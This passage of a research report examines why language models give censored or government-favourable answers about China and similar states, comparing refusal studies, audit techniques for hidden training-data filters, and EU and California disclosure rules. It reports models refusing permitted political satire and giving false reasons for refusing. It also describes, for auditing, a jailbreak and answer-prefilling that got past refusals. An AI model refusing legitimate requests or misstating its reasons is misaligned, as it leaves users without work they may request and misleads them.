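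Countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, and some of their languages, such as Turkmen, have little text online. A model's answers might be more polite in a language with less training text. But when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, they did not find the same pattern, so general politeness is a poor explanation. They also applied the method to vaccine schedules, a subject unrelated to propaganda. The results of this smaller study suggested that public health agencies shape models' answers in their national languages in much the same way.

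Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. They could identify only part of the text that the state had influenced, and nobody has a version of a commercial model trained without that text. They argue that influence through training data best explains all six results. They seem right that an effect exists, but its size in a commercial model remains unknown because the one experiment that measured it used a small model and an unusual order of training.

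#### Newer models

The models in the main language comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so Waight and colleagues repeated parts of the work on models available in spring 2026. In the original study, GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Claude Opus judged the Anthropic ones. The newer test, described on the companion page *Model Audit*, used a panel of six judges from different developers, including DeepSeek, which makes it less likely that one company's preferences decided the result. In Chinese, the newer models tended to be even more favourable to China than the older ones.

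Another companion page, *Cross-Model Audit*, describes how the team put nine models on a single scale. It treated each model in each language as a separate competitor, making 18 in all, and had judges choose the more favourable of two answers. A Bradley–Terry model, a method also used for ranking chess players, then gave each competitor a strength *a*, so that the chance of competitor *i* beating competitor *j* was

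*a*ᵢ/(*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ)

Here, "beating" means giving the answer more favourable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both languages, and its English answers included official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy". If only the language of the question mattered, a model answering in English would not have ranked so high.

### Chinese developers and foreign developers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compare four Chinese models with five American ones. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put these questions to the models, generally in 100 separate conversations each.

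| Model | Questions refused in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when they didn't refuse. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6–10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer, about internet censorship, praised the government for creating a clean online space and did not mention that it blocks foreign websites.

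Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese-language text were the main cause of the refusals, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the American ones when questioned in English. Pan and Xu concluded that the language of the training data could not account for the whole gap.

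Thirty of the questions tested whether the Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious in general. These questions concerned subjects that people in China can discuss, such as top leaders and some historical events. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so a general lack of ability probably doesn't explain the larger gap on the others. This test is less useful for judging the role of training data, because the subjects that censors suppress are also the ones that Chinese text covers least.

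Another possible explanation is China's 2023 rules for generative AI. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was based on a version released before those rules took effect, while the three that refused more came later. But this comparison relies on a single early model, and ChatGLM came out of a university project whose staff may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the censorship.

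### How both results can be true

Waight and colleagues mostly compared how favourable the answers were, while Pan and Xu counted refusals, short answers and errors. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the questions in Chinese, so the language of the question could hardly affect their refusal rate. Their answers could still have been much more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English, which a count of refusals would not show.

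Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o on their own questions. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts, in both English and Chinese. GPT-4o's Chinese answers were more favourable than its English answers 84% of the time. The same judge made both comparisons, so the results suggest that the choice of developer mattered more than the choice of language, though both had an effect.

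A plausible explanation is that state-influenced training text makes most models somewhat more favorable to the Chinese government when answering in Chinese, and that Chinese developers then add further controls. This would explain why American models answer differently in the two languages but rarely refuse, and why Chinese models refuse in both.

However, the developers' controls could include filtering the training data. The comparison between Chinese and English is valid only if the developer didn't filter the English text. If it removed criticism of the government in both languages, the model would be similarly ignorant in both, and the result would look like a rule added after pretraining. China's data standard requires separate filters for each language, and DeepSeek had described filtering "contentious content" for an earlier model. Pan and Xu therefore provide good evidence that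 Chinese-language text is not the whole cause, but weaker evidence that training data is not the whole cause.

Chinese regulators take an interest in both the training data and the controls around the finished model. According to Pan and Xu, officials said during a 2025 campaign that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for crawling the web. They also said that other companies had improved the models they use to recognise and block politically sensitive content. These changes came too late to affect the 2023 version of BaiChuan that refused 60% of the questions.

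### Refusals to criticise repressive governments

American models can also be reluctant to criticise authoritarian governments in English, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and its money comes from a trust that Meta funded. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, by asking about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

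For each place, the Board asked about a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. It used seven requests and repeated each one five times, which produced 13,524 usable answers. Two requests asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused these two requests 34% of the time for the restrictive places and 14% of the time for the permissive ones.

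The Board also estimated that, after accounting for the particular models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. Because the comparison covers only ten places, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 27. This figure is an average, and the models differed widely.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
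| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Both Gemini models come from Google and probably learned from much of the same text, yet one refused nearly a third of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. This suggests that the difference came more from post-training than from the corpus, though Google has not published enough about either to confirm this.

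The reasons the models gave for refusing were often false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and said at one point that it could not make one about "any other political leader", but it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia, where that law doesn't apply. A model's explanation of its refusal is also generated text, and may have little to do with the actual cause.

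Results for Taiwan suggest that local law alone does not explain the models' refusals. Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to be careful about any subject that Beijing disputes, either from how people write about Taiwan or from post-training that discouraged controversy.

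#### Caution without sympathy

A model that refuses to criticise a government doesn't necessarily favour it. When the Board asked for opinions, the models that answered were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, and that there were no good reasons to join a protest against the restrictive ones. The models mentioned risk in 57% of the answers that saw no good reason to protest against restrictive governments, compared with 12% of similar answers about permissive places. Warning people that a protest is dangerous may be sensible in Cambodia, but writing a limerick in Australia is much less dangerous.

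Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi, but it answered no when asked whether to support the Chinese Communist Party. Its written reasoning mentioned repression in Xinjiang and Tibet. Since it could produce criticisms of the Party, missing information can't explain the refusals.

By contrast, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers that expressed an opinion about the Chinese authorities were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56. The Board ran both models on Google's cloud service, used the same neutral system prompt for every model, and turned off Google's optional content filters. Because the models didn't run on DeepSeek's own servers, the company's run-time controls can't have produced these answers. They must have come from the models' parameters, which both pretraining and post-training affect.

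The Board suggests that weak associations in the training data explain some of the differences between places, and that post-training explains the more consistent behaviour. This explanation is reasonable, but the Board acknowledges that its test could not check it. The Board therefore wants companies to disclose any government requests that affect their models.

The test's main percentages also apply more narrowly than they may appear to. The Board chose the ten places deliberately, wrote all the requests in English and used only two kinds of critical material. It also counted bland or flattering poems as refusals. That is fair when the request was for satire, but it means the refusals include some answers that most people wouldn't call censorship.

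### Why an answer does not reveal its cause

The false answer about Liu Xiaobo could have arisen in several ways, and the answer alone does not show which. The developer might have filtered out the documents about him, leaving the model to generate an answer without them. The documents might have been in the corpus, but post-training might have rewarded answers that did not describe him as a dissident. The model might have been given a hidden instruction to avoid the subject. Or it might have made a mistake, as models often did in 2023.

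The problem can be stated using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after someone has seen the answer:

P(cause | answer) ∝ P(cause) × P(answer | cause)

A model's evasive answer is useful evidence of its cause only if some causes would produce it much more often than others. Suppose a data filter, post-training and a run-time control seem equally likely at first. If a filter would produce the evasive answer 40% of the time and each of the others would produce it 60% of the time, seeing the answer lowers the probability of a filter only from 33% to 25%. Asking the same question a hundred times helps very little, because repetition only gives a better estimate of how often the model answers that way.

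Researchers learn more by changing one condition and keeping others the same, but the usual comparisons still leave several causes open.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One model, questions in two languages | the developer and the model | text in each language, or uneven post-training or run-time controls |
| Several developers, one question | the wording and language | the corpus, any filtering of it, post-training or run-time controls |
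| One model, several governments | the developer, model and language | how the corpus describes each government, or caution taught in post-training |
| One model, before and after added text | the starting model and the later post-training | the added text and its place in the training order |

To isolate the effect of training data, researchers have to compare a model's answers before and after training it on added text. They can do this with an open-weight model, but not with a commercial one whose parameters and training data are private.

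If a model accurately describes an event in one conversation and refuses to discuss it in another, the developer can't have removed every account of the event from the model's sources of information. Llama 4 Maverick's comments on Xinjiang are an example. But a model that never mentions an event may still have learned about it, because post-training can suppress knowledge that remains in the parameters.

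Users can also occasionally see a run-time control at work. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot responded to certain questions by suggesting a change of subject and then erased the earlier conversation. A model can't delete a conversation by predicting text, so some other program must have done it. A well-designed control would leave no such sign, since it could rewrite the question or add an instruction without the user seeing.

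Web search is another possible cause, as with ChatGPT's citations of Grokipedia. According to FDD (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, chatbots often send users to state media because it is free, while many major Western news sites charge for access and block AI crawlers. The studies of model answers described above mostly tested models outside consumer apps, so they may underestimate how often this happens.

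The Llama experiment with translated question-answering examples suggests that post-training can also hide the bias from a skewed corpus. A company could train its chatbot to give balanced answers to the political questions that researchers usually ask. The bias might then show up only in less obvious tasks, such as summarising a news story or choosing which historical events to include in a school essay.

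## How a hidden filter could be detected

A refusal shows users that a subject is off limits, so they can look elsewhere, but only someone who already knows a fact will notice that it is missing from a model. Even then, a filter may not be the cause, because models lack many facts that few web pages mention. An investigator therefore has to show that the model has learned less about the subject than it would have from ordinary web text.

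One way to detect a hidden filter is to pair each sensitive event with a harmless one that appears on a similar number of web pages. If a model could describe most of the harmless events but few of the sensitive ones, rarity would be a poor explanation for the gap. Post-training, rather than filtering, could still be the cause, so outsiders need other tests as well, and the most conclusive ones require the developer's cooperation.

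### A precedent from Chinese search engines

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has recovered tens of thousands of hidden censorship rules without inside access. Its *Missing Links* (2023) distinguishes transparent censorship, in which a site gives a distinctive sign that it has blocked a search, from opaque censorship, in which results silently disappear. An empty page could also mean that nothing matched the search, so the researchers wrote searches that had to return something. On Microsoft's Bing, for example, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or a suspect phrase. If nothing came back, the phrase must have triggered a rule. They then shortened the phrase, often by half at a time, until they had isolated the words responsible.

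The researchers used about 506,000 terms from censorship lists found on other Chinese platforms to recover 60,774 rules. They also found that the number of rules is a poor guide to their effect. Baidu had 559 rules that contained the character for Xi Jinping's surname and limited results to approved websites. Bing had one such rule, but it applied to every search containing that character, so it affected more searches.

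This method works because a search engine applies its rules again to every search. The blocking built into Chinese chatbot services also operates while people use them, and *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* studies it through information leaks in the services' communications. A pretraining filter runs once, on documents, before the model exists, so questions put to the model can't trigger it again. Outside tests of a filtered corpus can therefore give only statistical evidence and can't recover the rule.

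### Comparing models and searching for refusals

The simplest outside test is to put the same questions to several models, as Pan and Xu did. *R1dacted* (2025) did this on a larger scale, collecting more than 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored, many related to China. A simple jailbreak got around most of the censorship. If the answers it released were accurate, this suggests that the censorship came from post-training rather than a pretraining filter.

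A fixed list of questions finds only what its author thought to ask. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, automated the search:

1. They asked a model about sensitive subjects and wrote the opening words of its answer themselves, such as the start of a list of forbidden topics. The model then continued the list.
2. Software removed duplicates.
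3. The model wrote six requests about each new topic and then tried to answer them. A topic counted as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time.
4. Each forbidden topic became a possible starting point for another round.

The researchers tested the method on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers had published the 36 topics they trained it to refuse. With 1,000 prompts, it found 30 of them according to the paper's breakdown by category, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model directly what it wouldn't discuss found 28 with fewer prompts. The automated search was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found refusals about Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system that direct questioning had missed.

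That version of R1 is Meta's Llama 3.3 with further training by DeepSeek. Llama answered questions on those subjects, so the refusals must have come from the later training. Rager and colleagues caution that their method can't normally identify the source of a refusal, but comparing a model with the one it was built from comes close to identifying it.

Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained R1 to remove its censorship. In tests, the full retrained model refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive topics, but a compressed copy, which stored its parameters less precisely to save computing power, refused all ten. Perplexity's public service was running the compressed copy until the company fixed the problem in April 2025. Auditors therefore have to test the exact version that people use.

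A search for refusals would miss a successful pretraining filter, because a model doesn't need to refuse questions about something it never learned. But writing the start of a model's answer can help distinguish suppression from ignorance. When Rager and colleagues began R1's reasoning with "I know that", it described the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which it otherwise refused to discuss. If a model showed no knowledge of a topic no matter how an investigator began its answer, while similar models knew the facts, a filter would become a much better explanation. When the researchers ran these tests, many commercial services, including OpenAI's and Google's, did not let users write the start of an answer.

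### Scoring answers for resemblance to censored text

A filter can also change how a model describes a subject it is willing to discuss. To measure this, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, the censored Chinese encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. On news stories, which it had not seen in training, the classifier was right 91% of the time. It labelled 93% of the articles from Chinese state media as censored, but also 13% of those from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

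With those error rates, the classifier is unreliable for judging a single answer. If a tenth of a model's answers resembled censored text, the classifier would flag about 21% of all answers, and more than half of those flags would be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues instead compared how often it flagged two groups of answers, which is safer if its error rates are similar for both.

Researchers asked seven Western models to "tell me about" more than 1,100 politically or otherwise sensitive subjects. They wrote each request in simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, and in traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording was the same in both scripts, so translation can't explain a difference in the answers. As a control, they asked the models about 491 ordinary nouns.

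GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini, and Llama 3.2 gave significantly more censored-looking answers in simplified Chinese characters than in traditional ones. But Llama's answers about ordinary nouns also differed between the scripts, so censorship is a convincing explanation for only three of the seven models. For the two Claude models, the classifier flagged far more answers in traditional characters, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

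Their broader conclusion, that every model showed censorship bias, depends partly on a loose test. They counted any significant difference in refusals between the two scripts as possible evidence of bias, regardless of which script had more. In total, the models refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times against 7,850), which is hard to attribute to mainland censorship. The researchers acknowledge that cultural differences and the amount of text in each script could also affect the results.

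The method needs a known body of censored text for comparison. China has an obvious one, but investigators would have nothing similar for a company that secretly filtered its corpus to suit its owner's opinions. The classifier could also miss an answer that omits the important fact but is written in an ordinary style.

### Testing whether a text was in training

A membership inference test estimates whether a model was trained on a particular document. Models usually predict text they were trained on a little better than similar text that is new to them, so an investigator can compare how well a model predicts the document with how well it predicts documents known to be absent from its training data.

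Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, tried one of the newest versions on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose corpus is public. They split each scientific paper into passages, combined several measures of how well the model predicted each passage, and gave extra weight to the few passages with the strongest signs of training. They then calculated

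*p* = (1 + *k*)/(1 + *n*)

where *n* is the number of comparison papers known to be absent from training and *k* is how many of them scored at least as high as the paper in question. A small *p* suggests that the model trained on the paper.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method identified 15.6% of the papers that were in the training data, compared with 4.2% for a simple measure of how well the model predicted the text. Other tests have also performed poorly. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) used a more powerful method that requires training many extra models for comparison. On models with up to a billion parameters, the chance that it ranked a training document above one from outside the training data stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, where guessing would give 0.5.

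*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pretraining corpus is so large, and a model sees each text so few times, that a single document leaves little trace. Most tests of whether a text was in the training data also need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which companies often don't provide. The paper's method needs only the words the model produces, and it matched the tests that use probabilities on five open models.

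These tests are even weaker for finding omissions, because they start from the assumption that a text is absent and check for evidence that it was present. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a filter removed a certain article. If Niu and colleagues' test finds no sign of the article, that chance rises only to 54%, because the test would also miss 84% of the articles that were in the corpus. The phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues used has the same limitation, since a model's failure to complete a phrase is only weak evidence that the phrase was missing from its training data.

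Testing a whole collection works much better. When half of a collection of 100 papers had been in Pythia's training data, Niu and colleagues' test almost always detected that the collection differed from papers that were not in the data. With 30 papers, it did so about 75% of the time. A newspaper could look for viewpoint filtering this way by testing 100 of its articles that criticise a government and 100 that praise it. If only the articles praising the government showed signs of having been in the training data, a filter might have removed the critical ones.

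Comparison articles that the model has certainly never seen are hard to find. Articles published after its release qualify, but they concern later events, and a change of subject can alter the scores by itself. Niu and colleagues saw a related problem in a test on medical answers. When they used too many long answers for comparison, the share of false identifications sometimes exceeded their 10% limit.

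### Traces in an open-weight model

Anyone who can download a model can look for further clues in its parameters and its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Many tokenizers are built by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces of text, so the order of the merges shows what was common in the tokenizer's own training text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate that the text used to extend Llama 3's tokenizer was 48% non-English and 30% computer code. The method estimates the shares of languages and broad types of text, so it would not show which opinions were missing.

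A filter might leave a trace if the developer built the tokenizer from the unfiltered text. A dissident's name that was common in that text could receive its own token, which the model would then rarely or never see in pretraining. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents ways to find such under-trained tokens from a model's parameters. However, tokens can also be under-trained for innocent reasons, and only common words get their own token. A developer could avoid leaving this trace by building the tokenizer from the filtered corpus.

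The opposite trace, words that stand out strongly in a model's parameters, could reveal upsampling. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically troubling words that stood out this way in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and interpreted this as a sign that they were over-represented in the training text.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internals of a Qwen model and a Llama model without specifying in advance what to look for. It found a pattern of activity tied to Chinese Communist Party positions only in Qwen, and one tied to American exceptionalism only in Llama. Strengthening the first pattern made Qwen write something close to propaganda about Tiananmen, while suppressing it led Qwen to give a more truthful answer to a question it normally refused. This again suggests that the model had learned about the event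 and that later training hid it. The same comparison might expose a filter if one model had a pattern for a subject and the other had none.

### Inspecting the filter and what it removed

An inspector with access to the developer's files can examine the filter directly, much as historians used censors' own lists to learn what was banned. A blocklist of dissidents' names would be easy to recognize, but a classifier has no readable list. The inspector would have to read the instructions and labelled examples used to create it, along with the logs showing its threshold and how much data each step removed.

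The files might leave out a secret filter, so the inspector should also run the declared filters again on a random sample of the raw text. Any document that passes them all but is missing from the final corpus needs an explanation. The political filter in the first worked example removed 1.47% of the documents it processed. If the developer had hidden that filter, a sample of 300 documents that passed every declared filter would include at least one that it had removed about 99% of the time.

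Sampling the discard pile works only if the developer stores each filter's discards separately. About a third of that political filter's discards were criticism of the government, compared with 0.5% of the text it started with, so even a sample of 100 would reveal the filter. But the developer could mix them with the discards from earlier cleaning, which for Olmo 3 removed 84.6% of the documents. If 0.5% of those earlier discards were also critical of the government, criticism would make up only about 0.58% of the combined pile, and an inspector would probably see nothing unusual.

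#### Tracing documents through a mild filter

A weaker bias is harder to see. Suppose a filter removes 6% of the documents that criticise a government and 2% of those that favour it. The ratio of critical to favourable documents then falls by only about 4% (0.94/0.98 ≈ 0.96). An inspector who saw only the kept corpus would have to know the original ratio precisely to notice the change.

The difference is much clearer if the inspector takes 500 documents of each kind from the raw text and traces them through the filter. On average, the filter would remove 30 of the critical documents and 10 of the favourable ones. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the inspector divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a random fluctuation:

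*z* = (*c* − *f*)/√([*c*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *f*)]/*n*)

Here *c* is the removal rate for critical documents (0.06), *f* is the rate for favourable ones (0.02) and *n* is the number of each kind (500). The gap of 0.04 is about 3.2 times its standard error of 0.0123. If the filter removed both kinds at the same rate, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance roughly once in 800 audits.

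Getting equally strong evidence from the kept corpus alone would take about 24,000 political documents, even if the inspector knew that the two kinds were equally common before filtering. Tracing takes only 1,000 because it measures the removals directly.

An inspector has to compare removal rates, because counts can mislead. If a filter removed 6% of 5,000 critical documents and 2% of 20,000 favourable ones, it would discard 300 critical documents and 400 favourable ones. Someone who looked only at the discarded documents might conclude that the filter was biased against praise.

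Labelling mistakes also weaken the result. The two readers in Stranisci and colleagues' study agreed only moderately about which sentences to keep, and readers may disagree about political criticism too. If a tenth of the documents in each group belonged in the other, the expected gap would shrink to about 2.6 standard errors. The result would be weaker still if many documents came from one website, since a filter tends to treat them alike.

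A statistically clear bias can still be too small to matter, as a 4% change in the ratio probably is. But small biases in several filters can add up to a large bias, so the inspector should trace the documents through the whole pipeline. Matching the documents for length and style would help rule out innocent causes, as in any test for viewpoint filtering.

### Proving which data trained a model

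Everything in such an inspection depends on the developer handing over the corpus it really used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check. The developer gives a trusted inspector the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The inspector then uses the fact that a model fits a text most closely just after training on it. For each document, the inspector calculates

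*M* = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer really used a document, *M* should jump between the saved copy before it and the one after it.

Choi and colleagues tested this on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by secretly skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of the text in part of a training run. Checking 1% of the documents was enough to distinguish each case from honest training. The new checks would take about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself. The inspector would then confirm any suspicion by repeating that part of the run.

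A developer might publish a balanced corpus and secretly skip the criticism during training. In the first worked example, criticism made up 0.5% of the documents, a tenth of the smallest share that Choi and colleagues tried to detect. But an inspector who has the corpus could test only the documents that contain criticism, which should make the omission much easier to find.

The method also requires the developer to derive the order of the training documents from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing even one document would change the order completely, so the developer can't easily invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the saved models. The method can still miss small secret additions, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training.

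The inspector also has to see the developer's trade secrets. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with cryptography. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one dataset and one model without revealing either. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that training on that dataset produced that model. Such a proof lets others check a calculation without seeing its inputs. An auditor can then ask, for example, how many pages from a list of banned newspapers are in the dataset, and receive an answer with its own proof. The paper demonstrates audits for copyright and censorship on neural networks, with little or no loss of accuracy.

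Such proofs still take too much computation to cover the full training of a large language model, according to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), and work on them is only beginning to produce prototypes, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* instead presents a way to prove how well a finished model predicts texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model. In its tests, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking a proof took less than half a second. This could give outsiders trustworthy scores for membership tests on private models, but it would not make the tests more accurate.

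None of these proofs would expose a developer who filtered the text first and then truthfully declared the filtered corpus. To make that filtering detectable, the developer would also have to commit to the raw collection. Much of that collection may come from Common Crawl, which is public, so an auditor could choose pages from it and ask for proof of which ones the developer kept.

### What each method would miss

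Researchers have not tried most of these methods on a political pretraining filter. The table's entries are judgments, based on how each method works, about whether it would detect each of four ways of tilting a corpus.

| Method | Removing 95% of criticism | Removing 6% of criticism and 2% of praise | Repeating praise seven times | Criticism that never reached the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models' answers | probably, but not the cause | no | perhaps, but not the cause | only if other models learned it |
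| Searching for refusals | no | no | no | no |
| Scoring resemblance to censored text | perhaps | no | perhaps | perhaps, but not the cause |
| Membership tests on collections | probably | no | perhaps | perhaps, but not the cause |
| Tracing documents through the filter | yes | yes, with about 500 of each kind | only if the records count copies | no |
| Proof of training data | only with the raw text | only with the raw text | yes | no |

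The last column includes upstream control. If a government has already stopped newspapers from printing criticism, an inspector could read every rule, rerun every classifier and correctly conclude that the developer filtered nothing by viewpoint. Searching the corpus for official wording, as Waight and colleagues did, can show what a government added, but finding what it suppressed requires an independent record to compare the corpus with. In an earlier project, Citizen Lab compared thousands of Chinese Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in two mainland encyclopedias to look for gaps. King, Pan and Roberts saved social media posts before censors could delete them.

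A crawler can also miss text that was never censored, because the site blocks crawlers, requires a password or has few links to it. An inspector could find some of these omissions by comparing the crawler's list of sites with an independent directory, such as one of newspapers run by exiles.

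## Rules and institutions that could limit misuse

The most reliable tests for a hidden filter need the developer's raw text, filtering rules or logs, and few developers will hand these over unless required to. The European Union and California require developers to publicly describe their training data. Neither law is likely to expose a viewpoint filter, because both mainly cover where the text came from, not what the developer removed.

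### The European summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-weight. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form companies must fill in. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

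On the form, a company describes the kinds of content it used and ticks one of three boxes for the amount of text, of which the highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens". It names the large public datasets it used and lists the web domains from which its own crawlers collected the most content. The list only has to cover the top 10% of domains, or fewer for a small company.

These answers describe the corpus after filtering. Suppose two developers start from the same Common Crawl scans, and one removes 95% of the criticism of a government, as in the first worked example. Their corpora would differ in size by about 1.5%, so they would almost certainly tick the same box and would name the same dataset. The list of domains would reveal little more. A newspaper might be missing from the list because it is small or blocks crawlers, and its articles might still have reached the corpus through Common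 Crawl. Companies also don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mix their sources, so the form would not reveal upsampling.

Two parts of the form touch on removal. A company that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its "general approach" to choosing that part, though "quality filtering" would probably be enough. It must also describe in general terms how it removes content that is illegal under EU law, such as terrorist material. The instructions for that question exclude "data selection practices", such as filtering to make a model more capable, so they would also exclude a political filter that an owner called quality control or that a government outside the EU had ordered. The Commission says it chose to keep companies' curation methods confidential to protect trade secrets.

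OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model's training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but doesn't give a filtering rule or the amount removed. Where the form asks for domains, it lists categories such as legal resources and community sites. The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from SpacexAI (formerly xAI), uses almost the same words. It adds that the company generated training data with its own models, including Grok 4.3, and used other models for purposes such as adding data in subjects where specialised text was scarce. This could describe Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge or, just as well, ordinary practice.

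Both companies name one outside list they use to exclude websites, the US Trade Representative's public list of piracy markets. Anyone can look up the sites on it, and naming it doesn't seem to have revealed either company's trade secrets. Developers could be equally specific about many of their other blocklists.

Enforcement seems to have produced more training data summaries, but not very informative ones. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any as of March 2026. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 from all developers by early August and 80 by early December. It lists another 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one.

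AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's received C+ and D+, Grok 4.5's received C for both, and DeepSeek-V4's received D+ for both. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model with an open corpus, received A and A+. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August that no company had named the sites it crawled, and that Grok's summary described no measures against illegal content. A version dated five days later adds one sentence mentioning keyword rules and classifiers, which public criticism may have prompted. The AI Office is now investigating whether companies comply.

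### California's question about cleaning

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The text of the law on FindLaw lists twelve topics, including whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. Developers therefore have to give a reason for any cleaning, which the European form doesn't require, but they don't have to say what they removed.

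OpenAI states in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that it uses "a variety of techniques to process our datasets" to improve performance and accuracy. An owner who regarded opposing opinions as errors could honestly say the same. Anthropic's first filing was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

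xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises the arguments. The company says that the law is vague, forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets, and that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, and that they help people work out where a model's biases might come from.

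In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while xAI's case against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still comply.

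One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The answer matters for any law stronger than the current one, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls modest on its face. A duty to publish filtering rules would reveal much more about how a company works, and courts might treat those rules as editorial choices that the First Amendment protects. But free speech is also an argument for disclosure. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting transparency, argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems that are becoming part of online life.

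AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition. That law might work against a company that lied about why it filtered its data. It would be harder to use against one that gave a vague but true answer.

### Three kinds of misuse

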